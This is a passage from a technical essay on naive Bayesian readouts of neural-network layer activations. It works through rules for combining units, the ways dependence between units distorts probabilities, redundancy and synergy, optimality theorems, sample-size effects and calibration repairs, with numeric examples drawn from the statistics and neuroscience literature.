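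The curves let the readout use a response that rises and then falls, or the reverse. Suppose a unit's pre-activations are centred on zero for both shoes and bags, with a standard deviation of 2 for shoes and 1 for bags. The log-likelihood ratio is then 0.375z² − 0.693, which favours "shoe" whenever z is above 1.36 or below −1.36. If the classes are equally common, this rule is right for about 66% of images. A linear classifier using this unit has only one cutoff. The best cutoff is right for 58% of images, and logistic regression would give the unit a weight of zero.

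A linear probe can only fit a straight line to each unit's response, while a naive readout can fit a curve but can't adjust it for the other units. Additive models include every linear function, but the naive readout is limited to the one whose curves are set by each unit's own densities. In the LDA example, unit B has the same distribution in both classes, so its fitted curve is flat, and no amount of data would give it the slope of −0.67. A kernel readout can therefore beat a linear probe on one layer and lose to it on another. These scores don't show that the layer's information is linear when the probe does better, or that the units are independent when it does worse.

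Rubinstein and Hastie used two simulated variables to compare naive Bayes, which fits each variable's curve separately, with an additive model that fits the curves jointly. One class formed a ring around two mounds of the other. An additive model was correct for these data, and the independence assumption was false. With unlimited data, naive Bayes would have an error rate of 9.0%, worse than the additive model's. With only 25 training examples per class, however, naive Bayes averaged 11.1% and the additive model 11.4%, a small gap but several times its standard error. With the 6,000 images per class of Fashion-MNIST, a readout should benefit much less from fitting the curves separately.

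### Averages, votes and one very confident unit

Instead of multiplying the units, a researcher can average their posteriors, take the median, or count how many units assign the higher probability to each class. These rules differ most when one unit is far more certain than the rest. Suppose shoes and other images are equally common, four units each give a 70% probability of a shoe, and a fifth gives 0.1%.

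| Rule | Result for "shoe" | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 3% | Not a shoe |
| Average of posteriors | 56% | Shoe |
| Median of posteriors | 70% | Shoe |
| Majority vote | 4 votes of 5 | Shoe |

Under the product rule, it would take nine units at 70% to outweigh the fifth unit's 0.1%. That weighting is correct if the fifth unit's distributions are correct and the units are independent given the class. In that case, the other rules discard the layer's strongest evidence. But if the 0.1% comes from a badly fitted tail, one bad fit outweighs four good ones. Averaging limits the damage because no unit can change the average by more than 1/N. Voting limits it in the same way, but counts a unit at 51% the same as one at 99.9%.

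With only two units and two classes, averaging and multiplying always lead to the same choice, as Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) prove in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*. If the units' posteriors for one class are a and b and the priors are equal, the average exceeds one half when a + b > 1. The product favours that class when ab > (1 − a)(1 − b), which simplifies to the same condition.

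Kittler and colleagues derive averaging as an approximation to the product, valid when each posterior is close to the prior. Their full rule scores each class by

(1 − N) p(y) + p(y | z₁) + … + p(y | z_N)

which reduces to a plain average only when the priors are equal. The correction matters for the three gates at the start of this section. Each of them alone put the probability of a shoe below 50%, so a majority vote goes three to nil against "shoe", and the plain average is 27%. The full rule gives "shoe" a score of 0.60 and everything else 0.40, in agreement with the product. A researcher who pools posteriors from classes of unequal size has to correct for the prior under either rule.

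Kittler and colleagues also show why averages tolerate bad estimates. A small error e in a posterior p changes the product of the posteriors by a proportion of about e / p, but changes their sum, and therefore their average, by a proportion of e divided by the total. If a unit's true posterior is 0.02 and the estimate is off by 0.01, the product changes by 50%, while a sum of 3 changes by about 0.33%.

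This difference had a large effect in their experiment on handwritten digits from US mail. They combined four classifiers, each of which was right on 91% to 95% of 2,213 test images. Averaging raised the accuracy to 98.05%, the median to 98.19% and a majority vote to 97.96%, but the product lowered it to 84.69%, below any of the four alone. The product did badly because a single classifier could rule out the correct digit by giving it a probability of zero. It did better in another test on handwritten digits. Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, found that the product was among the best rules, along with the mean and median, and the best of all for linear classifiers. Kittler, in *A Framework for Classifier Fusion*, later recommended the same smoothing that keeps a gate's estimate above zero, and reported that it greatly improved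 the product rule.

These experiments pooled a few accurate classifiers, whereas a layer has many weak ones. Voting works poorly for gates when there are many classes. Each gate has only two states, so it can vote for at most two of ten classes, although its percentages may help to tell all ten apart. Averaging keeps those percentages but doesn't accumulate evidence. If 100 independent units each give a 60% probability of a shoe, the average is still 60%, while the correct probability is almost exactly 100%.

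Another option is to raise each posterior to the power 1/N, multiply the results, and rescale. Neculae and colleagues use a weighted form of this rule to combine whole networks that make predictions about the same input, and the combined error is guaranteed to be no worse than the networks' average error. The powers sum to 1, so the prior counts exactly once, and 100 uninformative units leave the odds at 9 to 1. When the priors are equal, the rule picks the same class as the full product but with far less confidence, because it divides the total evidence by N. Dividing by N is correct if all the units repeat the same evidence, but it makes the confidence far too low if each unit contributes evidence of its own.

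## How dependence between units distorts the product

Two layers with the same curves and percentages for every unit get the same naive readout, even if their units depend on each other in different ways. The product may be exactly right for one layer but far too confident for the other. It may also miss information that the other layer's units carry jointly, or weight those units so badly that adding a useful one lowers accuracy.

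### Counting one piece of evidence a hundred times

Suppose half of all images show shoes and half show bags, and a layer has 100 gates. Each class has its own on/off pattern, and the two patterns differ at every gate. 99% of shoe images produce the shoe pattern, and the other 1% produce the entire bag pattern. Likewise, 99% of bag images produce the bag pattern, and 1% produce the entire shoe pattern. The correct odds that an image with the shoe pattern shows a shoe are therefore 99 to 1. We can determine which pattern is present from any one gate, so the other 99 gates add no information.

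In the naive readout, each gate multiplies the odds of "shoe" by 99, because 99% of shoes and 1% of bags put the gate in its observed state. The product over 100 gates is 99¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 4 × 10¹⁹⁹ to 1. The readout still picks the right class for 99% of images, which is the best possible accuracy. But it assigns equally extreme odds to the wrong class for the other 1%, and each of those images adds 663 bits to the total log-loss. The average log-loss is 6.6 bits, compared with 0.08 for the correct odds and 1 bit for a readout that ignores the layer and always assigns 50% to each class.

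The later layers of the networks that Davel and colleagues trained come close to this situation. They counted the patterns in use by calculating the perplexity, which is e raised to the entropy of a class's on/off patterns in natural-log units. The perplexity is 1 if all images of a class share one pattern. It was very near 1 in the later layers, and it is 1.06 in the example. Real mistakes are unlikely to involve a complete switch from one pattern to another, but an image that shows most of the wrong class's pattern will still get a wrong answer with near certainty. The activity of retinal cells is also redundant. *Clustering of Neural Activity* describes how this activity falls into a discrete set of clusters, and cites an estimate of roughly tenfold redundancy in the tiger salamander.

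When units repeat the same evidence, the predicted probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, for wrong answers as well as right ones. A researcher can also test for repetition by running the readout on ten randomly chosen units from a layer of a hundred. If it makes about as many mistakes as the full layer, the other ninety units mostly repeat the evidence from those ten, and the confidence they add is unjustified.

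Repeating evidence can change the chosen class if that evidence favours the wrong one. Suppose one unit favours "bag" by a factor of 8 and another, independent unit favours "shoe" by a factor of 3. The correct answer is "bag", but if the layer also contains an exact copy of the second unit, the product favours "shoe" by 9 to 8.

Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, give a more extreme case. A machine reports an unknown number 10,000 times, with a random error each time, but only the first two reports are independent, and the rest are copies of the second. The best estimate gives half the weight to the first report and half to the rest combined. Someone who assumed all the reports were independent would give the first a weight of 1/10,000, which would roughly double the variance of the estimate.

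### Information that only the combination carries

A naive readout can miss a signal that depends on whether two units agree, as with the earlier pair of on/off units. Suppose the two units agree for shoes and differ for bags, and all four combinations are equally common.

Neither gate alone carries any information about the class, but together they carry one bit. Every likelihood ratio is 1, so the naive readout returns a probability of 50% for every image. If the percentages were estimated from a finite sample, the probabilities would be slightly off 50% and the readout's choices would be arbitrary.

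This failure is harder to notice than overconfidence. The readout assigns each class a probability of 50% and is right half the time, so its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Its log-loss is 1 bit, the same as for two units unrelated to the class. Only a joint readout can distinguish the two cases. It could tabulate every pair of gates, but a layer of 100 gates has 4,950 pairs, and even a full table of pairs can miss information. If the class depends on whether an odd or even number of three fair gates are on, no pair of them is informative.

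The next layer can make such information available to a naive readout. Let a and b be 1 when gates A and B, respectively, are on and 0 when they are off, and let two new ReLU units compute a − b and b − a. The first unit is on only if gate A alone was on, and the second only if gate B alone was on. A bag turns on exactly one of these units, and a shoe turns on neither.

If either new unit is on, the likelihood for "shoe" is zero and the readout outputs "bag". If both are off, the likelihood is 1 for "shoe" and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "bag", so the readout outputs "shoe" with a probability of 80%. The correct probability is 100%, so here dependence makes the naive readout assign too low a probability to the right answer. The readout's accuracy has risen from 50% to 100%, although the new layer holds the same single bit.

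### A useful unit that makes the readout worse

The third error affects the weights. For example, two units might have Gaussian pre-activations with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class. The average for shoes is higher than the average for bags by 1 for the first unit and by 0.3 for the second, so both units are informative.

A linear readout with weights w scores an image by the weighted sum of its two pre-activations. The squared discriminability of the readout is the squared gap between the classes' average scores, divided by the variance of the score within a class:

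D = (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Here δ is the list of mean differences, (1, 0.3), and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. If the classes are equally common, the accuracy is Φ(√D / 2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) uses formulas of the same form for recorded neurons, replacing δ with the rate at which each neuron's average response changes with the stimulus.

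With the first unit alone, the gap is 1 and the variance is 1, so D is 1.00. The naive weights are 1 and 0.3, the mean differences divided by the variance. The gap between the average scores is then 1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.09. The variance is

1² + 0.3² + 2 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.57

so D is 1.09² / 1.57, or 0.76. The second unit widens the gap by 9%, but it also increases the standard deviation by 25%, because it mostly repeats the first unit's variation.

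The best weights are those of LDA, Σ⁻¹δ, and inserting them in the formula for D gives

D = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = (1² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.61 / 0.36 = 1.69

| Readout | Weights | Squared discriminability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear | 2.11 and −1.39 | 1.69 | 74% |
| First unit alone | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 69% |
| Naive | 1 and 0.3 | 0.76 | 67% |

As in the earlier LDA example, the best readout subtracts the second unit to remove shared variation. Here, removing that variation helps more than using the unit's own weak evidence for "shoe". The naive readout adds the unit instead and performs worse than the first unit alone.

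The naive pair can do worse than the first unit alone even when the correlation is well below 0.8. If the mean differences are 1 and r, with r between 0 and 1, this happens once the correlation exceeds r(1 + r²) / 2. That threshold is 0.16 for r = 0.3 and only 0.05 for r = 0.1. For two equally informative units it is 1, so adding the second never hurts. The risk comes mainly from weak units that are correlated with strong ones.

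Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020), in *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, found this effect in recordings from rat retinas and reproduced it in a model of two cells. In the model, a naive readout, which treats the cells as independent, did worse with both cells than with one when their correlation was strong and had the same sign as the relation between their average responses. They also simulated a grid of cells, each responding mainly to its own patch of the image. When the patches overlapped little, a cell's neighbours carried little evidence about its patch, and the naive readout of the whole grid often did worse than that one cell. This agrees with the low thresholds for weak units.

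A researcher can look for wrong weights by adding units one at a time, starting with the most informative. If held-out accuracy rises and then falls, the later units are reducing accuracy. Poorly fitted densities can cause the same pattern, so it helps to repeat the test with the gate estimate, which involves no curve fitting.

### The sign rule

Whether correlation helps or hurts depends on its direction relative to the difference between the classes. For two units with variance 1, mean differences δ₁ and δ₂, and within-class correlation ρ, the two discriminabilities are

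D(naive) = (δ₁² + δ₂²)² / (δ₁² + δ₂² + 2ρδ₁δ₂)

D(best) = (δ₁² + δ₂² − 2ρδ₁δ₂) / (1 − ρ²)

If the units were independent, both would equal δ₁² + δ₂². The product δ₁δ₂ is positive if both units are higher for the same class and negative if they favour different classes. Neuroscientists call this relation between average responses "signal correlation", to distinguish it from the noise correlation ρ. When δ₁δ₂ and ρ have the same sign, the images of a class spread out along the line that joins the class averages, so the classes overlap more. Hofmann and Chacron (2018), in *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways*, call this a parallel structure. In an opposite structure, the signs differ, so the images spread out across that line and the classes overlap less.

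For the naive readout the rule is exact. Its denominator grows when ρ and δ₁δ₂ have the same sign and shrinks when they have opposite signs, at any strength of correlation. For the best readout, opposite signs always help, because they raise the numerator while the correlation lowers the denominator. Matching signs hurt at first, but as ρ approaches 1 the denominator approaches zero and the discriminability recovers. For mean differences of 1 and 0.3, the values are:

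| Within-class correlation | Best readout | Naive readout |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 4.36 | 1.95 |
| 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 1.69 | 0.76 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second unit adds nothing, even for the best readout. Above about 0.55, the correlated pair is better than an independent pair would be, as long as the readout accounts for the correlation.

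Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013), in *The sign rule and beyond*, prove the general version for populations of any size and for three measures of information. If the noise correlation of every pair has the opposite sign to its signal correlation, the population carries more information than it would with independent noise. Noise correlations with the same sign as the signal correlations are guaranteed to reduce information only when they are very weak, because each measure is a convex function of the correlations. As these correlations grow stronger, the information can fall and then rise again, as it does in the table.

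Weak correlations can have large effects in a wide layer. Suppose 100 units each have a mean difference of 0.3, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Independent units would give a discriminability of 9 and an accuracy of 93%. The correlated units give 0.83 and 68%, and adding more units of the same kind cannot raise the discriminability above 0.9. This loss occurs because the correlation reduces the information in the layer. The naive weights don't contribute to it, since equal weights are best for identical units. However, the naive readout still assigns probabilities as if its accuracy were 93%.

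If half the units have their preference reversed, so that 50 are higher for shoes and 50 for bags, and all the correlations stay at 0.1, the naive readout subtracts one group from the other. This cancels most of the shared variation. The discriminability rises to 10 and the accuracy to 94%, slightly better than with independent units. A researcher can therefore infer little about the damage to a naive readout from a layer's average correlation without also knowing which class each unit favours.

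The effect of correlations between neurons can depend on how their responses are weighted. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* studied recorded neurons whose responses rose and fell together. Removing these correlations improved the performance of a simple pooled response by 44% on average, but had no systematic effect when the weights were optimized. An effect that is small in pairs of neurons can also be large in a population. In a model that Averbeck and colleagues describe, correlations of at most 0.1 changed the information in a pair of neurons by less than 1%, but reduced the information in a few thousand neurons by a factor of almost 25.

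### Redundancy and synergy

Redundancy and synergy compare the information in a group of units with the total of what the units carry separately. For two units,

synergy = I(Y; z₁, z₂) − I(Y; z₁) − I(Y; z₂)

The value is positive when the pair carries more information than its two units' separate contributions added together, and negative when it carries less, in which case the shortfall is the redundancy. The two gates whose agreement defines the class have a synergy of 1 bit. In the layer of 100 gates, the whole layer carries 0.92 bits, the same as each gate alone, so the redundancy is 91 bits.

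It is tempting to take redundancy as a sign that the naive assumption has failed, but redundancy can occur without any within-class dependence. The synergy can also be written as

synergy = I(z₁; z₂ | Y) − I(z₁; z₂)

The first term measures dependence between the units within classes, and the second measures it over all images. If two units are independent given the class, the first term is zero, so they can be redundant but never synergistic. The two shoe gates in the first example are on for 80% of shoes and 10% of everything else. The naive readout is exactly right for them, even though they have a redundancy of just under 0.2 bits.

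Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2003), in *Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Population Codes*, describe two pairs of model neurons that differ only in how the neurons within each pair depend on each other. In terms of gates, each gate is on for half of the shoes and for nothing else, and shoes make up half of all images. In one pair, each shoe turns on exactly one of the two gates, while in the other, the two gates are always on or off together.

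| | Exactly one gate on for shoes | Gates always match |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the pair | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| Synergy | +0.38 bits | −0.31 bits |
| Correct probability of a shoe when both are off | 0% | 33% |
| Naive probability of a shoe when both are off | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy, best and naive | 100% | 75% |

The separate percentages are the same in both pairs, so the naive readout gives the same answers for both. It overstates the chance of a shoe for the synergistic pair and understates it for the redundant one. Yet whenever a better readout would pick the right class, the naive readout picks it too.

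A synergy of zero does not show that neurons transmit independent messages either, because the two terms can cancel. Averbeck and colleagues give the same warning about zero redundancy. Averaging over all firing patterns can hide even more dependence. Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011), in *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, found that simultaneous spikes in the retina were redundant, while patterns in which one cell fired and others stayed silent were mostly synergistic. These effects partly cancelled, leaving the mild average redundancy that earlier studies had reported.

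### How large the violation is, and why size is a poor guide

The conditional total correlation measures the violation of the naive assumption directly:

C = H(z₁ | Y) + … + H(z_N | Y) − H(z₁, …, z_N | Y)

The sum is the entropy the units would have within a class if they were independent, and the last term is their actual entropy within the class. C is zero exactly when the units are independent given the class. For two units, it equals the within-class term of the synergy formula, I(z₁; z₂ | Y). In the 100-gate example, each gate has a within-class entropy of 0.081 bits and so does the whole pattern, so C is 99 × 0.081, or 8.0 bits. For two Gaussian units, C is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

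The examples show no relation between the size of C and the loss of accuracy. In the new case in the first row of the table, two units can each take 1,024 values, and the second always copies the first. Shoes produce the lower 512 values and bags the upper 512, and each value occurs equally often.

| Example | C | Best accuracy | Naive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit and its exact copy | 9 bits | 100% | 100% |
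| 100 gates, one pattern per class | 8.0 bits | 99% | 99% |
| Two gates whose agreement defines the class | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| Two Gaussian units, correlation 0.8 | 0.74 bits | 74% | 67% |

Changing the last correlation from 0.8 to −0.8 leaves C at 0.74 bits but raises the naive accuracy to 76%.

To see why, let e(y) be the logarithm of the true probability of a pattern within class y, divided by the product that the naive readout uses. C is the average of e(y) over images of the class itself. The class choice depends on a difference between classes instead:

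true log-odds of a shoe = naive log-odds + e(shoe) − e(bag)

If the product is wrong by the same factor for both classes, the errors cancel and even the probabilities are right. If the errors don't cancel, the choice of class changes only if their difference is large enough to reverse the sign of the log-odds. For an image with the shoe pattern over 100 gates, the naive log-odds are 663 bits, and the errors e(shoe) and e(bag) are 1.4 and 658 bits. The true log-odds are therefore about 6.6 bits, a hundredth of the naive value, but they still favour "shoe".

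As Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar, in *An analysis of naive Bayes classifier on low-entropy distributions*, point out, a classifier is optimal if it picks the most likely class, whatever its probabilities, and several theorems state when naive Bayes does so. Latham and Roudi describe a family of distributions in which strong dependence has no effect on the correct probabilities:

p(z | y) = φ(z) exp(h(y)·z + ψ(y))

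The factor φ(z) can contain complicated dependence, but it is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule. A naive readout can still fail if it uses the wrong h(y). The two Gaussian units belong to this family because both classes have the same covariance. The correct h(y) is Σ⁻¹ times the class averages, but the naive readout uses the averages alone, so its weights are wrong.

Measuring C for a whole layer is also difficult, because its last term requires the joint distribution that the naive readout was meant to avoid. In the first two layers of their networks, Davel and colleagues found that almost every one of the roughly 1,000 test images in a class had its own on/off pattern. The observed entropy of 1,000 different patterns is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, whatever the true entropy is. If 100 gates were independent and each was on half the time, their entropies would sum to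 100 bits. Subtracting the observed 10 bits would then give a C of about 90 bits, when the true value is zero.

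## Why the chosen class can be right when the probabilities are wrong

Accuracy measures how often a classifier ranks the correct class first, so errors in its probabilities matter only if they change which class ranks first. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, used this to explain why naive Bayes works on data that violate its independence assumption. In their simplest example, the true probability of a class is 51% and naive Bayes gives 99%, but both favor the same class, so no classifier could make a better choice.

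Domingos and Pazzani's theorem covers two classes and one case at a time. The naive choice is optimal exactly when the true probability and the naive probability fall on the same side of 50%. A readout is optimal on a whole layer only if this holds for every pattern of values that occurs. Domingos and Pazzani show that the condition holds in half the volume of all possible combinations of true probabilities and naive scores. This is no better than chance, since scores unrelated to the truth would also fall on the right side half the time. The theorem proves that independence is unnecessary for an optimal choice, but it doesn't explain why naive classifiers so often choose well.

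Their example of a copied variable gives a better idea of the tolerance. Suppose a layer has a unit, an exact copy of it, and a third unit that is independent of both given the class. With equal priors, let p be the probability of a shoe given the first unit and q the probability given the third. The correct choice is "shoe" when q > 1 − p, while the naive readout gives "shoe" when q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). These rules disagree for about 10% of all pairs of p and q. As more copies are added, the naive readout approaches a rule that depends only on the first unit, and the disagreement rises towards 25%.

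### Perfect accuracy at 50% confidence

Domingos and Pazzani prove that naive Bayes classifies every example correctly when the class is a conjunction, meaning that membership requires several conditions at once. Suppose a layer has ten gates, all on/off patterns are equally common, and an image shows a shoe only if all ten gates are on. If any gate is off, the naive readout gives "shoe" a probability of zero, which is correct. If all ten are on, the true probability is 100% and the readout gives 50.3%, but it still chooses "shoe" because 50.3% is more than half.

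A small change to the rule can make the readout choose the wrong class. Suppose the layer has 25 gates and an image shows a shoe whenever at least 8 are on. Domingos and Pazzani calculate that the readout also chooses "shoe" when 6 or 7 are on. Its accuracy is still 98.0%, because few patterns have so few gates on, but always answering "shoe" would score 97.8%. The readout misclassifies 91% of the images that don't show a shoe. Its weights are all equal, as they should be, and only its cutoff is wrong, so subtracting 2 from the log-odds of "shoe" corrects every error.

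Domingos and Pazzani also compared naive Bayes with three other learning methods on 28 data sets. Naive Bayes averaged 79.1% accuracy, against 76.2% to 77.6% for the others. They measured the dependence between pairs of variables within each class and found that it explained at most 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes compared with the other methods. On diabetes records, where the average dependence was 0.146 bits, naive Bayes scored 74.5% and the best other method 73.8%. On chess endgames the dependence was only 0.015 bits, yet naive Bayes scored 88.0% and every other method at least 96.9%. The other methods date from the 1990s and most of the data sets are small, so the averages are weak evidence of how naive Bayes compares with a modern joint readout. The weak relation between dependence and accuracy matches the worked examples in the previous section.

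### Dependence that cancels

Kuncheva (2006), in *On the optimality of Naïve Bayes with dependent binary features*, proves that two gates can depend on each other without affecting any choice. The proof requires two equally common classes and the same covariance between the gates in both. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of a class's images that turn each gate on, and let c be their covariance within the class. Then

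p(both on | y) = q₁q₂ + c

p(only the first on | y) = q₁(1 − q₂) − c

and the other two patterns work the same way. If c is the same for shoes and bags, it drops out when the two likelihoods are subtracted, so the naive product and the true probability favour the same class. With unequal priors, c is multiplied by a different prior for each class and no longer cancels.

Kuncheva tested how much this matters on 10,000 randomly generated pairs of gates with varying priors. When the covariances were equal, naive Bayes made an avoidable mistake for 13% of the pairs, and its error rate averaged 0.18 percentage points above the minimum. When the covariances could differ, the figures were 32% and 1.35 points. With three gates, equal covariances don't guarantee the right choice even when the priors are equal, but they still reduced the average excess error from 5.6 to 1.6 points.

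This may help explain why naive readouts work well in the late layers that Davel and colleagues studied, where each gate is on for either none or almost all of a class's images. Two gates that are each on for 99% of a class can't have a covariance above 0.0099, however strongly they depend on each other. All the covariances are therefore close to zero, and so nearly equal across classes.

The effects of dependence can also cancel between units. Asafu-Adjei and Betensky, in *A Pairwise Naïve Bayes Approach to Bayesian Classification*, describe a theorem by Harry Zhang that writes the true odds as the naive odds times one correction factor per unit. Knowing the values of the units that a unit depends on multiplies the probability of its own value by some amount, and the unit's factor is that amount for shoes divided by that amount for bags. The factor is 1 if the dependence is equally strong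 in both classes. Factors of 4 for one unit and 1/4 for another also leave the odds unchanged. Repeated evidence inflates both the naive odds and the necessary correction, so a correction can overturn even extreme naive odds.

### A limit on the loss for Gaussian units

For Gaussian units, Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher’s linear discriminant function, ‘naive Bayes’, and some alternatives*, derive a limit on the accuracy that the naive weights can cost. They assume two equally common classes with the same covariance matrix. After rescaling every unit to variance 1, this becomes a correlation matrix R. Let δ again be the list of mean differences. Discriminability here is the square root of the earlier D, and the naive readout's share of the best possible value is

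r = δᵀδ / √(δᵀRδ × δᵀR⁻¹δ) ≥ 2√K / (1 + K)

where K is the largest eigenvalue of R divided by the smallest. The eigenvalues are the variances of the layer's values along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors.

The bound comes from the Kantorovich inequality, and splitting δ into its components along these directions shows why it holds. If sₖ is the share of δ's squared length along direction k, and λₖ is the variance there, then

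1 / r² = (Σ sₖλₖ) × (Σ sₖ / λₖ)

If δ lies along one principal direction, the product is λ × 1/λ = 1, and the naive readout loses nothing. In the worst case, half of δ's squared length lies along the direction with the most variance and half along the one with the least. The product is then (1 + K)² / 4K, which gives the bound.

For two units with a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so K is 9 and the bound is 0.6. The earlier example, with mean differences of 1 and 0.3, has a ratio of 0.67. Mean differences of 1 and 0 give exactly 0.6, and two equal differences give 1. If the best readout is right for 90% of images, the bound guarantees the following:

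| K | Smallest possible share of discriminability | Guaranteed naive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 9 | 0.60 | 78% |
| 30 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 60% |

Bickel and Levina estimate K at about 30 for a set of gene measurements from leukaemia patients, and therefore expect naive Bayes to do reasonably well. It did, but a K of 30 guarantees only 67% accuracy where 90% is possible, so the guarantee does little to explain the result.

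The guarantee rules out a large loss when K is small, but it also weakens as a layer gets wider. If every pair of units has a correlation of 0.1, K is about 12 for 100 units and 112 for 1,000, and the guaranteed share falls from 0.53 to 0.19. A large K doesn't always mean a large loss, though, because the naive weights are still the best ones at any width if all the mean differences are equal.

### Few samples favour the naive readout

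Finding the best weights requires knowing the correlations between units. For a layer of 1,000 units, a joint readout has to estimate 499,500 covariances. Bickel and Levina compare naive Bayes with LDA, which they call the Fisher rule, as the numbers of units and training samples both grow. If the number of units grows faster, LDA's worst-case error approaches 50%, the same as random guessing. The worst-case error of naive Bayes approaches the limit set by the eigenvalue bound, as long as the logarithm of the number of units grows more slowly than the number of samples.

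LDA fails because it needs the inverse of the covariance matrix. With fewer samples than units, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and the usual substitute uses only the directions in which the training samples vary. Suppose 1,000 units are independent and the best readout would be right for 90% of images. With 100 training images, the samples span about a tenth of the directions, which contain on average about a tenth of the squared mean difference. LDA is then right for at most about 66% of images. The naive readout needs only the 1,000 variances, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate them. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford describe naive Bayes as an extreme form of regularization, which means restricting a model so that it fits less noise.

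The naive readout still has to estimate the class averages, and the errors in those estimates add up too. Fan and Fan show that naive Bayes can do as badly as guessing when it uses every variable and there are very many of them. Suppose a few independent units together allow 90% accuracy, and the researcher has 50 training images per class. Adding 1,000 uninformative units lowers the naive readout's accuracy to about 68%, and adding 10,000 lowers it to about 56%, because each uninformative unit receives a small random weight. Bickel and Levina avoid this problem by assuming that the class averages shrink along the list of variables in a known way. The units of a fully connected layer have no such order, so a researcher with few images should first drop units that don't help on held-out data.

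*Idiot's Bayes* (Hand and Yu, 2001) reviews the evidence and explanations for the success of naive Bayes. Kuncheva lists two explanations from this literature besides the ranking argument. The first is that naive Bayes estimates fewer parameters, so it overfits less. The second is that researchers often discard correlated variables before they fit it. Only the first applies to a naive readout of a whole layer, which still includes the overlapping units.

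In a simulation, Domingos and Pazzani generated random logical rules over 16 to 64 binary variables and compared naive Bayes with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. With unlimited data, C4.5 would make no errors, while naive Bayes would be wrong in 30% to 35% of cases. But naive Bayes was more accurate with up to about 1,000 training examples, and it kept its lead on larger training sets when there were more variables.

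If a naive readout beats a joint one, the reason may be scarce data, even if the units depend on each other strongly. Repeating the comparison with more training images helps to test this, because a joint readout that suffers only from scarce data will catch up. Scarce data matters most for recordings of brain cells, where an experimenter may have a few hundred trials. On Fashion-MNIST, a layer of 1,000 units would have 60 training images per unit.

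### How far off the probabilities are

For Gaussian units with variance 1 and equal priors, the error in the confidence has a simple form. Among images with a given naive score, the correct log-odds are

correct log-odds = (δᵀδ / δᵀRδ) × naive log-odds

In the two-unit example, the factor is 1.09 / 1.57, or 0.69, so a naive probability of 90% should be 82%. For the earlier layer of 100 units, each with a mean difference of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.1 with every other unit, the factor is 0.09, so a naive probability of 99.9% should be 65%. The readout gives its chosen class a probability above 99% on 68% of images, and it is wrong on 27% of those. If half the units favour the other class, the factor is 1.11 and the readout is slightly underconfident.

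Domingos and Pazzani provide some evidence from a set of mushroom records. They added a constant to the naive log-odds, which moves the cutoff away from 50%, and chose the constant that gave the highest training accuracy. Accuracy on new records rose from 93.9% to 96.2%. Moving the cutoff could not have helped if the naive probabilities had been calibrated, because the best cutoff would already have been 50%.

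Comparing the accuracy of two layers depends only on how often the right class gets the highest probability. Researchers need calibrated probabilities to measure information in bits, because log-loss penalizes unjustified confidence. They also need them to report how certain a classification is, or to accept only classifications above a threshold such as 99%. *Naive Bayes for regression* explains that numerical predictions are also more sensitive than classification to errors in the probabilities. Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares (2017), in *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?*, cite earlier work in which naive Bayes did substantially worse at such tasks than at classification.

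Even the choice of class needs calibrated probabilities if the class frequencies change. For example, the layer of 100 correlated units might give a naive probability of 99.9% that an image shows a shoe when the correct probability is 65%. If shoes then fall from half of all images to 1%, updating the prior lowers the naive probability to 91% and the correct one to 2%, so the readout still chooses "shoe", which is now the wrong choice.

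### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to raise the product of the likelihoods to a power below one. The earlier rule used the power 1/N, but this repair uses the exponent that gives the lowest log-loss on held-out images. The best exponent is 0.09 for the 100 correlated units and 0.01 for the 100 gates that all repeat the same evidence. With equal priors, the repair doesn't change which class is chosen. In the earlier example where a copied unit outweighs a better one by 9 to 8, the odds move closer to even but still favor the wrong class. A single exponent also can't suit a layer in which some units repeat each other and others are independent.

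Recalibration replaces the naive probability with the frequency of the class among held-out images with similar scores. The simplest version for two classes fits a slope and a constant to the log-odds. The constant can move the cutoff, which fixes the example with 25 gates. Recalibration needs labelled images that the researcher can't use for fitting the densities. It also can't separate images with the same score. When the class depends on whether two gates agree, both the naive and recalibrated readouts give every image 50%.

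The researcher can recover that kind of information by fitting a joint distribution to two or more units and treating the group as a single factor in the product. Domingos and Pazzani tested two ways of choosing the first pair, one that picks the pair with the strongest dependence within classes and one that picks the pair that most improves cross-validated accuracy.

| Data | Naive Bayes | Joining the most dependent pair | Joining the pair that most improves accuracy |
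|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or (two variables differ) | 46.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Chess endgames | 86.8% | 90.3% | 93.4% |
| Mushrooms | 94.0% | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| Artificial rule with six variables | 92.8% | 90.1% | 96.9% |

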